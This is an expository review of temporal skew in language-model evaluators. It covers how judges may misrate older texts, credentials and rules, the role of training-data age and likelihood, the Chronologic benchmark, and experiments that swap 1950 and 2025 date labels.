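# Temporal skew in language model judgments about people and artifacts from earlier eras

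## What temporal skew is and when a date should matter

Temporal skew is a systematic error in a language model's judgments that depends on the era of the person or thing being judged. Organisations now use language models to mark essays, rank search results, screen job applicants and apply rules to cases, and some of those essays, documents and applicants come from earlier decades or centuries. The error can favour either older or newer items. When it favours newer ones it is called recency bias, a term that in other work can also mean favouring whatever comes last in a prompt.

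Suppose a model compares two applicants for a job as an analyst. One earned an upper second in mathematics at an English university in 1975, and the other earned a first, the next class up, in 2020. The two classes come from different scales. According to *Maintaining the credibility of degrees* (2022), a brief by the Office for Students, England's university regulator, 7.3% of graduates gained firsts in the mid-1990s, a share that had hardly changed since the 1960s. Until then, universities had mostly graded students against others on the same course. They then moved to fixed criteria, and by 2019-20 the share of firsts had reached 35.9%.

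To judge the applicants fairly, the model has to interpret each degree class by the grading standards of its year. A student who came tenth in a course of a hundred would probably have missed a first in 1975 and gained one easily in 2020, so the degree class alone does not put the younger applicant ahead, and the model has to look at the rest of the two files. It may still have a good reason to choose the 2020 graduate, such as a programming language that the job needs and only the younger applicant knows. The verdict is unfair if the model just ranks "first" above "upper second", or marks the older degree down for its age when that age doesn't matter for the job.

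Dismissing every recent first as inflated would be just as unfair. Firsts made up 37.9% of degree results in 2020-21, and the Office for Students found that changes in the make-up of the student body did not explain 22.4 percentage points of that. It allows that better teaching or harder work may account for part of the unexplained share. The grading scale has also shifted again since then. *Top marks fall by a fifth at some universities amid grade deflation* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that firsts fell for the third year in a row in 2023-24, to 29% across the UK.

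### How an evaluator model works

An evaluator model, or LLM judge, is a large language model used to score, rank or choose between texts, people or cases. Its prompt contains the material and usually a rubric, which gives the criteria for a good answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the judge scores a single item, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity; picks the better of two items; or scores an item against a reference answer. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, uses the third format. The judge gets the exam task, a reference solution and the solution to be marked, and it gives marks on several dimensions for a total out of 100. The researchers convert this total to the 0–18 scale of German law exams, on which a raw score of 50 becomes a 4, the lowest pass.

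Choosing between two items is the simplest format to experiment on. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, answer "1" or "2", and add a brief reason. The prompt doesn't specify whether "correct" means correct today or correct when the answer was written, which matters a good deal if one answer is seventy years old. The written reason doesn't settle this either, because it is also generated text and can omit whatever influenced the verdict.

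The judge's prior knowledge and assumptions come from training, in which developers adjust a model to better predict each next token (a word or piece of one) in a very large body of text. The training cutoff is the date after which that text includes little or no material. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for the company's current models. Because a cutoff marks only the end of the training text, two models with the same cutoff could differ widely in how much text from 1900 or 1975 they learned from. Coverage of the last months before the cutoff also tends to be thin, because people keep writing about events long after they happen.

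Likelihood is the probability a model assigns to a text. At each position the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The total is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 adds ten. Training lowers the total on the training text, so writing that resembles that text gets a high likelihood and unfamiliar writing gets a low one. Likelihood measures only how expected a text is, so a very good line of verse may get a low likelihood while a cliché gets a high one.

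A language model's verdict is also a prediction. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) allows the judge to return only "A" or "B" and measures the strength of its preference from the probabilities of those two tokens. The probability of the answer "A" differs from the probability of text A, so a model could assign very low probabilities to the tokens of an eighteenth-century letter and still prefer that letter.

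### Measuring the error against a deserved score

A lower score for old things proves nothing until one knows what score they deserved. So the definition needs a reference verdict: the score $r$ that an item deserves under the right standard. If the model gives the score $s$, its error is $s - r$, and temporal skew is the difference in average error between eras:

$$\text{skew} = \overline{(s - r)}_{\text{old}} - \overline{(s - r)}_{\text{new}}$$

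A negative value is recency bias. The invented scores below, out of 10, show why the subtraction matters. In the 1960s, many doctors told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. Doctors now advise laying them on their backs, because sleeping on the front raises the risk of sudden infant death.

| Item | Deserved score | Model's score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infant sleep advice, 1965 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
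| Infant sleep advice, 2020 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Poem, 1820 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Poem, 2020 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The model's scores for the two pieces of advice differ by seven points, but the skew is zero because the model scores both one point too harshly. Its scores for the poems differ by only one point, with a skew of −2.

Testing experts worked through the same problem long before language models. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), written in reply to a request that the University of California drop admissions tests, cites the profession's standards, under which score gaps between groups "should trigger heightened scrutiny" but do not by themselves show that a test is biased. That reasoning holds even though the Council had tests to defend and its statement does not show that those tests were fair.

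Subtracting the average error also removes general harshness, which psychologists of testing call severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, lists severity among the classical rater effects, along with halo (one good impression colouring every mark) and drift over time. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how to pull general severity apart from severity towards one group. They had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness, on a scale that human ratings had already fixed, and fitted this model:

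$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k - \beta$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks rating $k$ over the next lower one. On the right, $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness on the human scale, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the survey question, $\alpha$ is the rater's general severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for that rating. The last term, $\beta$, is the rater's extra severity when a comment targets a particular group. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human, a difference that $\alpha$ captures. But 82 of the 126 $\beta$ terms also differed significantly from zero. For example, every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general severity would predict. Testers call this differential rater functioning. Temporal skew is $\beta$ with the item's era in place of the target group.

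Measuring skew against human judgments has a weakness. If people also undervalue old prose, a model that copies them will show a skew of zero. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to using past human hiring decisions as the standard, and instead builds pairs of résumés with a known right answer.

The deserved score also depends on the question. A parent should not follow the 1965 advice, and even a 2 out of 10 may be too high for it. But whether the doctor who gave it did a competent job should be judged by the standard of the time, which is the rule, scale or meaning in force when the thing judged was made or done. By that standard, the doctor may have done well. A model that fails the doctor for not knowing a later finding shows temporal skew, even though it is right about how babies should sleep.

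### Relevant and irrelevant dates

Castleman and colleagues give a useful way to decide when an attribute should count. For a given job, they divide everything in a résumé into relevant attributes, such as required skills, and irrelevant ones, such as a name or an unrelated hobby. A candidate who has all of a rival's relevant attributes and at least one more must rank higher, and two candidates with the same relevant attributes must rank equally. A model that picks the weaker candidate, or does not choose when one is clearly better, has "over-assessed" the weaker one.

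In some cases it is clear whether a date is relevant. The year on a bus timetable or a tax table is relevant, because an old one will mislead whoever uses it. The date on an expired first-aid certificate is relevant too. The year a poem was written is irrelevant to whether it is better than another poem.

A graduation year fits neither side well, because it is not a merit in itself but does determine what "first" means. "Ignore all dates" is therefore a poor general instruction. Removing the dates from the two applications above would stop the model from penalizing anyone for the year 1975, but it would also remove the one fact the model needs to interpret the degree.

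The two rules also offer little help with the analyst's job. They give an answer when one candidate has all the other's qualifications, which is almost never true of people who graduated 45 years apart. Reasonable recruiters could disagree about the right verdict, so a test built on such a pair would be open to the same disagreement.

### Five routes by which age enters a verdict

The simplest way a date can affect a judgment is through a label attached to the item, whether or not the label is true. Marioriyad and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt claiming that a response was written "recently (in 2025)" or "a long time ago (in 1950)", without changing the response. Since the dates were made up, they carried no information about quality.

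Old language can cause temporal skew even when a text has no date label. A letter from 1790 may have "shew" for "show" and sentences that run to half a page. A model that marks the spelling as a mistake is applying a convention the writer never had. It may also misread a word whose meaning has since changed, and so judge something the writer did not say.

A person's age is separate from a text's age, since a 70-year-old can write a report today. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes applicant-screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against older workers, among others. The ruling did not decide those claims. However, when *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations gain more from hiring younger or older workers, nine leaned towards older workers, mostly by small margins.

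The date matters in the opening case because the credential was awarded on an old scale, and the same problem exists outside England. In *Grading in American Colleges and Universities*, Rojstaczer and Healy (2010) collected historical grades from more than 80 American institutions and found that averages had risen by roughly 0.1 points per decade since the 1960s on a 4.0 scale. Grades rose sharply in the 1960s and then stayed flat or fell for about ten years, so a uniform correction of 0.1 points per decade would misjudge some people, depending on when they graduated.

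Finally, a date can matter because a rule has since been replaced. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, so whether a driver who kept left in Stockholm in 1966 broke the law depends on the earlier rule. A model that has learned only the present rule, or has learned both but applies the more familiar one, will wrongly answer that the driver broke the law.

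Real cases combine these routes. The 1975 graduate's application has a stated date, an old credential, an easily estimated birth year and perhaps a job title that no longer exists. If a model scores that application too low, we can't tell from the score alone which of these caused the error.

### The hypothesis and the two claims inside it

The hypothesis under test is that language models judge old things unfairly because they learn mostly from recent text. It combines two claims, that the skew exists and that the training data cause it, which need different evidence. Comparing the models' verdicts with the deserved verdicts across eras is enough to show that the skew exists. To show the cause, researchers would have to vary the training data or rule out rival explanations some other way.

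Much of the experimental work so far tests whether temporal skew exists. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) changed only the dates on passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant to a search query, and found that the models they tested favoured passages with newer dates. They write that the bias "may be learned from pre-training data", but they could not rule out other causes. Marioriyad and colleagues leave the role of training data to future work.

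If a test changes only the date label on a passage, the wording stays the same, so the low likelihood of old prose cannot explain a change in the verdict. The model must have learned to associate dates with quality, and it did not need training data that was mostly recent to do so. Writers in every decade have said that new findings replace old ones, so a model could learn the association from text balanced across periods. It could also learn it after the main training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer.

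An imbalance in training data seems a more plausible cause of the skew for old language and replaced rules, where a model may have seen far more of the present form than of the earlier one. It seems least plausible for a person's age, because recent text includes many young and old people. The cause matters for reducing the skew. Adding older text should help if the training mix is responsible, but a model that has learned that newer is better could still prefer the later date.

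## How mostly recent training text can make old prose look unlikely

The training explanation for temporal skew holds only if a model that has read little old text assigns old prose a lower likelihood, and a model acting as judge then marks unlikely text down. The first claim has good evidence, at least where the spelling and phrasing are old. The evidence for the second comes from chatbot answers and translated exam questions, and newer studies make it look weaker than it did in 2024.

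### How much old text models read

Most training text comes from the web, which has existed only since the early 1990s, but web pages can contain much older prose. A page fetched in 2024 may contain a chapter of Jane Austen, and the crawler records when it fetched the page, not when the chapter was written. Older writing reaches a web crawl only if someone has scanned or typed it, so the old prose in a crawl probably leans towards works that people still read and quote.

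Digitised books fill part of the gap in older text. Institutional Books, a collection from Harvard Library, holds 242 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) draws 98% of its 54-billion-token English corpus from that collection. The corpus covers 1700 to 1913, but most of it dates from 1800 to 1900. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford estimate in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

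Old text is plentiful, but it is a small part of a large model's training data. If a developer added all of Institutional Books to 15 trillion tokens of web text, the books would make up about 1.6% of the total. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training mix, so the share for a given model is usually unknown.

The supply of text is also uneven across earlier periods. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chronologic* that the archive available for training peaks in the century before 1931, because of publishing practices and because copyright no longer restricts works from those years. Many books from the decades after 1930 are still in copyright and predate the web. Relative to how much people wrote, training text may therefore be scarcest for the middle of the twentieth century. If so, a model could handle the English of 1890 better than the office memos of 1955.

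### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier than the official one

A model's effective cutoff is the date whose text and facts it matches best, and it can be earlier than the official training cutoff. Luo and colleagues cite *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) for the finding that the two dates differ even in modern models.

Old copies of web pages are one likely reason a model can favor wording from well before its training cutoff. Suppose a crawler collects pages in January 2024 and finds the current version of an encyclopedia article, along with nine copies that other sites made in 2019 and never updated. A model trained on all ten will predict the 2019 wording better than the current one. Developers try to delete duplicates, but they can miss copies that differ by a few sentences. Training data also includes little text from the last months before any cutoff, which further favors older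 wording.

An evaluator model with an official cutoff in 2026 may therefore be most at home with text from a few years earlier.

### From scarce text to low likelihood

To compare texts of different lengths, researchers usually divide the total bits by the number of tokens, which gives an average, $b$. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $2^b$. An average of 4 bits per token is a perplexity of 16, the same as guessing among 16 equally likely tokens each time. Text with a high perplexity has a low likelihood for its length. When two models split text into tokens differently, researchers divide the total bits by the number of bytes or characters to keep the figures comparable.

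Now suppose that 1% of a model's training text is old. In the old part, "shew" follows "allow me to" one time in 16. In the new part it never does, and "show" follows one time in 16 instead. These numbers are invented. Training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the whole mix, so the probability of the next word $w$, given the text so far $c$, is

$$P(w\mid c) = P(\text{old}\mid c)\,P_{\text{old}}(w\mid c) + P(\text{new}\mid c)\,P_{\text{new}}(w\mid c)$$

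Here $P(\text{old}\mid c)$ is the probability that the passage is old, judging by what has come before.

| Chance that the passage is old | Probability of "shew" | Cost in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (no clue to the period) | 1/1600 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 1/32 | 5.0 |
| 99% | about 1/16 | 4.0 |

When the context gives no clue to the period, a language model assigns "show" a surprisal of 4.0 bits and "shew" 10.6 bits. The 6.6-bit difference exists only because the training text contains less of the old spelling.

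The clues matter a great deal, however. Once a letter has used "hath" and mentioned the mail coach, an ideal model would treat it as old and expect "shew" almost as readily as a model trained on nothing but old text. The extra cost even has a ceiling. The mix gives any text at least 1% of the probability that the old part alone would give it, so

$$-\log_2 P(\text{text}) \;\le\; -\log_2 P_{\text{old}}(\text{text}) + \log_2 100$$

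The last term is 6.6 bits for the entire letter. Over 500 tokens that comes to about 0.013 bits each, which is negligible.

So a small share of old text causes a lasting penalty mainly when the model has learned old prose badly. If the training text contains only 16 old passages with "allow me to", there is a 36% chance that none of them continues with "shew", which leaves the model with no direct evidence for the word. Neural networks partly compensate by generalising from similar phrases, but rare forms are still harder to learn. The absolute amount of old text therefore probably matters more than its percentage.

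Real models also make poor use of clues about when a text was written. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, tested this with Polish words that now end in "-cja" but were often printed with "-cya" before 1918. Two modern Polish models used the newer spelling in 96% and 99% of these words. Adding a header announcing a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling barely changed the figures (97% and 98%), but placing four genuine passages from the period before the prompt lowered them to 45% and 77%. Both models were fairly small and not trained to follow instructions, so a current chatbot might respond better to the header.

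### Old prose scored by modern and period-trained models

Researchers can measure the penalty by comparing a modern model with a period-trained model, one trained only on text written before a cutoff date. Several now exist. TypewriterLM, from Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a cutoff of 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Talkie-1930, from Levine and colleagues, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930.

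Kocur trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The largest, with 349 million parameters, needed 1.15 bits per byte to predict unseen scanned documents, mostly newspapers and magazines. Bielik-1.5B, a modern Polish model more than four times its size, needed 1.58. The gap almost vanished on literary works of the period in modernised spelling, at 1.09 against 1.11.

Old spelling and scanning errors probably account for much of the modern model's difficulty with the newspapers. Another possible reason for the narrow gap on the literary works is that they are freely available online, so Bielik may have been trained on them. Either way, age alone did not make prose from the 1800s unlikely.

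The age of the subject seems to matter even less. Luo and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured how unlikely each description was under several models. Under the period-trained models, descriptions of events after their cutoffs were less likely. Under Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, descriptions of events from every era were about equally likely. The descriptions came from Wikipedia, so their wording was modern even when the events were old. A modern model should therefore not penalize a modern essay for being about 1750, though it might penalize an essay written in 1750.

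### The Chronologic test

The largest comparison in English is Chronologic, a benchmark by Underwood and colleagues with 866 questions about writing from 1831 to 1930. It is based on 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, school textbooks and novels. Nearly all the correct answers are passages from these texts, because no one today can reliably write like a person of 1870.

The questions fall into three groups. In 359 cloze questions, the model has to supply a missing phrase or sentence. In another 273, it has to write a short passage or a line of dialogue that suits a given setting. The remaining 234 test knowledge, inference and whether the model can decline to answer. One of these asks what a 1924 radio handbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The right reply is "insufficient information", because the antenna did not exist until the 1940s.

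Every question comes with a description of its context, such as a technical discussion by a US Army engineer in 1861. The researchers mostly avoided famous books, which models may have memorised. To check for memorisation, they deleted names from passages in 16 of the books they used and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

Chronologic has two scoring methods. The likelihood method gives the model the true answer and three to seven wrong ones, and counts the answer with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. Some wrong answers contain factual errors, and others are in the wrong style for the period. When there is one true answer, a random guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

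| Model | Cloze (%) | Passages and dialogue (%) | Knowledge and inference (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie-1930, base version | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after training on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Qwen 2.5 7B scored below chance on the cloze questions. A model that merely lacked knowledge of the period would score at about chance, so this one must have favoured the wrong answers. Underwood and colleagues think this happened because the answers are long enough for style to determine their likelihood, which favours modern phrasing. On knowledge questions, where answers are often a few words long, the modern models came much closer to Talkie-1930. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored only 2.2 points higher on cloze than the 7-billion one.

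#### How closely the two Talkie models match

The two Talkie models come closest to a causal test of the training hypothesis. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base* has the same architecture as Talkie-1930 and was trained on the same amount of text, 260 billion tokens. Its text comes from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Levine and colleagues add that both models were trained with the same amount of computing power. Changing the training text therefore more than doubled the cloze score.

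However, part of the gap may reflect the kind of writing rather than its date. Talkie-1930 was trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases, while its twin was trained on web pages. A model trained on books from 2010 might also have outperformed the web model.

Scanning errors are another difference. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Scanning errors should have put Talkie-1930 at a disadvantage, which makes its lead more impressive, unless familiarity with scanned text helped it on a benchmark drawn from scanned books.

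Some text from after the cutoff slipped through Talkie-1930's filters, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who used Talkie in a psychology experiment, warn in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that no available model differs from a period-trained one only in its cutoff.

#### What a little period text did to Qwen

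Comparing Qwen 2.5 7B with a further-trained version of itself avoids some of these problems. Underwood and colleagues trained the model on 119 volumes published between 1875 and 1924, none of which were in the benchmark. Its cloze score rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to Talkie-1930's score.

The 119 volumes came to 14.6 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Institutional Books. That is far too little to teach a model the English of the period from scratch. Qwen had probably learned a good deal of it already, and the extra training raised $P(\text{old}\mid c)$ in the formula above, the probability it assigned to the coming text being old. The descriptions of context had given the date all along, so this fits Kocur's finding that a stated date had little effect and real old prose had more. It also suggests that the original training mix matters partly because it sets a default, which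 a developer can shift with little extra training.

The test may make the effect look larger than it is, because modern language models wrote many of the wrong answers. On the 346 questions with the finest scoring, these machine-written answers were scored as more likely than the true answer 55% of the time, compared with 37% for passages from other real sources. Part of the apparent bias against old prose may therefore be a bias toward machine-written prose, which Talkie-1930 could not have learned from books.

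The percentages are also based only on each model's top choice. The models are much closer on Brier score, which measures how far all the assigned probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). Talkie-1930 scores 0.157, while its web twin and the original Qwen 2.5 7B both score 0.163.

### Knowing a period without expecting its prose

Meaningful likelihoods are hard to get from closed models and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. So Underwood and colleagues also scored answers that models wrote themselves. For 520 simpler questions, the evaluator model Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each model's answer with the real one, without labels, and passed the model's answer if it was at least as good. The researchers had first tested the evaluator on answers known to be right or wrong, and both its error rates were below 5%.

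The other 346 questions needed partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with several real and false ones, and a statistical model turned the wins and losses into a score. The researchers set the scale so that real period passages average 90. In a check on 90 pairs of answers, human readers agreed with these rankings 69% of the time and with each other 67% of the time.

| Model | Cloze | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
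| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 |

The large reasoning models easily scored highest when models had to write the missing text themselves. The base version of Talkie-1930, which had the best cloze score by likelihood, got 1.5 out of 100 on this task. Assigning high probability to period prose is evidently a different ability from answering questions about the period.

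A model can learn a lot about a period and still assign low probability to its prose. Much of what a modern model learns about the 1870s comes from histories and encyclopedias written in modern English. Training on these texts teaches the model facts about the decade, but not to predict sentences written in it.

The two scoring methods also measure different things. A likelihood score depends on every word of one particular passage. Underwood and colleagues give the example of a medical textbook from 1888: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model wrote that the "primary driver of blood flow" is the heart's contraction and relaxation. A model may be able to explain the physiology correctly and still give "real cause" and "ventricular stroke" low probabilities. When it writes freely, it needs to produce only one acceptable answer, and a reasoning model can draft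 and revise before answering.

Even so, the best models don't write quite like people of the time. A separate model trained to date prose dated GPT-6 Astra's answers only four years too late on average, but a detector trained to tell real period prose from machine imitations gave those answers 23.7 out of 100. Underwood and colleagues found that models exaggerate what is unfamiliar about the past, adding "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and making women too pious. One would expect this if the models still assign a low probability to ordinary period prose. For GPT-6 Astra, that explanation is a guess, because nobody measured its likelihoods in this study.

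### Models that lean towards the past

If the newest text always dominated training, models should predict the newest prose best. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, tested this with a benchmark called FreshBench. They collected text of known date from sources such as BBC news, Wikipedia and research papers, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to predict it. They call it nostalgia when a model needs more bits for text closer to its release date, which means it predicts older text better, and neophilia when it needs fewer.

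The models showed more nostalgia on BBC news than on Wikipedia, where their prediction loss stayed roughly level. The difference comes mostly from the texts. GPT-4o classified about 500 samples, labeling 98% of the Wikipedia articles as historical in content and 92% of the BBC articles as recent. An article called "History of India" may be new to Wikipedia in 2017 but contain no news. The size of the bias also varied between models, and Zhu and colleagues expected neophilia to be less common than nostalgia.

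The models' knowledge was also skewed towards the past in a second test, on predicting the outcomes of events. This is consistent with an effective cutoff earlier than the official one.

The research papers, by contrast, became sharply more predictable around March 2024, when use of ChatGPT was at a peak. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like language models. If they are right, a model can assign high probability to new prose even if it was trained on nothing from that year.

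FreshBench covers only a few years on either side of a model's release, so its older texts date from around 2019, not 1820. But it rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that newer text is always likelier. For many models, likelihood probably rises until somewhat before the cutoff and then falls. A judge that followed likelihood could therefore favour an article from 2019 over one from 2025, which would be temporal skew towards the older item.

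### Whether unlikely text gets lower ratings

This affects a verdict only if evaluator models reward likely text, and two papers reported that they do. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave likely sentences higher scores than humans did, and unlikely sentences lower scores. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar preference for low-perplexity text in ratings of summaries.

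*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used the idea to explain why models favour their own answers. It drew on 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two chatbots. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

The researchers then sorted pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity and counted how often judges and people chose each one. Five of the six models clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, four of them more strongly than people did. Whether a judge had written the likelier answer itself made little difference for most of the models. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text.

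Without the comparison with people, the result could simply mean that likely answers tend to be better. The weakness is that the explanation was not tested on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable. Later runs with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern as the other models tested.

Newer work supports a smaller role for likelihood. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers in 9,312 trials. All four gave extra support to answers from their own family. On average, a judge assigned each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families. When the researchers adjusted for likelihood, the extra support shrank by 61%, a result they call descriptive rather than proof of cause. The judges were also inconsistent, changing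 their choice in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Other results link self-preference more strongly to factors other than likelihood. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies judges that mark answers against yes-or-no criteria. Their self-preference was associated more with answer length and their ability to recognise their own work than with perplexity.

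*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. This is compatible with familiar wording causing self-preference elsewhere, but also with the simpler view that earlier studies mistook quality for bias. Selections labeled as the judge's own still scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than the same selections labeled as another model's, which familiar wording cannot explain. A date is also a label, and may have a similar effect.

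The closest parallel to old prose is a foreign language that is less common in a model's training text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave judges exam questions with one answer in English and the other in a different language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. This judge still favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

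By analogy, a judge might mark down a letter from 1790 not only because the text is unlikely but also, for example, because the judge doesn't understand it. The analogy is limited because the English of 1790 is much closer to modern English than Chinese is.

These studies establish a link between likelihood and ratings for chatbot answers, summaries and similar modern text. None of them tested historical prose, and the nearest result in Chronologic suggests the opposite. Underwood and colleagues took reasoning models' answers that had scored below half marks and asked each model to choose between its own answer and the real period text. The models chose the real text 71% to 84% of the time. Models usually assign higher likelihood to their own wording than to other people's, so a judge that followed likelihood alone should have chosen its own answer.

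However, those answers were poor even though the question specified the period. An evaluator judging which of two undated essays is better doesn't have that information.

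## What happens when only the stated date or the author's stated age changes

An evaluator has to guess the age of an undated essay from its wording, but a label states it. Labels are the easiest way to study how age affects judgments, because testers can attach any label to any text. Two experiments from one research group swapped the labels between paired texts and found good evidence that several judge models from 2024 and 2025 favoured text with a recent date. A third experiment, on search results, reported the same bias, but its design makes even random changes look like a preference for newer text.

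### Swapping 1950 and 2025

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pairs of human-written texts. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions answered in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for judging creative writing. Each judge saw every pair twice. The first time, the prompt dated the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950. The second time, the researchers swapped the dates but kept the texts in the same order.

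The verdict shift is the difference between how often the judge chose the first text under the two labellings:

$$\text{verdict shift} = P(\text{first} \mid \text{first is 2025}) - P(\text{first} \mid \text{first is 1950})$$

| Judge and material | First text chosen when labelled 2025 (%) | First text chosen when labelled 1950 (%) | Verdict shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, answers | 72 | 42 | 30 |
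| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77 | 61 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77 | 73 | 4 |

A judge that ignores the labels has a shift of about zero, even if it favours the first text, because that preference raises both rates equally. Gemini chose the first story about three-quarters of the time under either labelling. This could be position bias, or the better stories may have happened to come first. The share of comparisons in which a judge chose the text with the newer label equals 50% plus half the shift. For GPT-4o on answers, that share was 65%.

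Marioriyad and colleagues extended the test to six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. On stories, the shift towards the 2025 label was 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o, 29 for Qwen3-235B and 31 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, shifted by 71 points, choosing the story with the newer label more than 85% of the time. On answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted by 13 points, GPT-4o by 30, Qwen3 by 32, and Gemma and Llama by 37 each.

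GPT-4o's shifts of 30 and 16 points are identical to those in the first study. They probably come from the same runs, so I would not count them as a replication.

The words "recently" and "a long time ago" in the labels may account for some of the effect. A label with only "1950" could have a smaller effect.

Both studies compare one labelling with its reverse, so they can't separate a bonus for 2025 from a penalty for 1950. The distinction doesn't matter when a judge compares an old text with a new one, but it does when a judge scores texts one at a time. A penalty would lower the scores of all the essays in an archive from 1950, while a bonus for texts from 2025 wouldn't change them.

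The judges favoured the 2025 label even though their preference for human-written stories should have helped the older texts. All six preferred stories labelled as human-written to stories labelled as machine-written, by 7 to 45 points, and a story from 1950 can hardly have come from a language model.

### How much could be chance

With only 100 pairs, chance can move these figures by several points. Treating the two labellings as separate samples, the standard error of GPT-4o's shift on answers is

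$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{100} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{100}} \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 17 to 43 points, well clear of zero. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on stories, the shift is 4 points with a standard error of 6.1, so the data fit a small preference for either label or none at all.

By this formula, the standard error for 100 pairs is at most 7.1 points, so a shift needs to be about 14 points to stand out from chance. On stories, the judgments of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma and Qwen3 shift by far more than that. GPT-4o's shift by slightly more, Llama 3 70B's by about that much, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by less.

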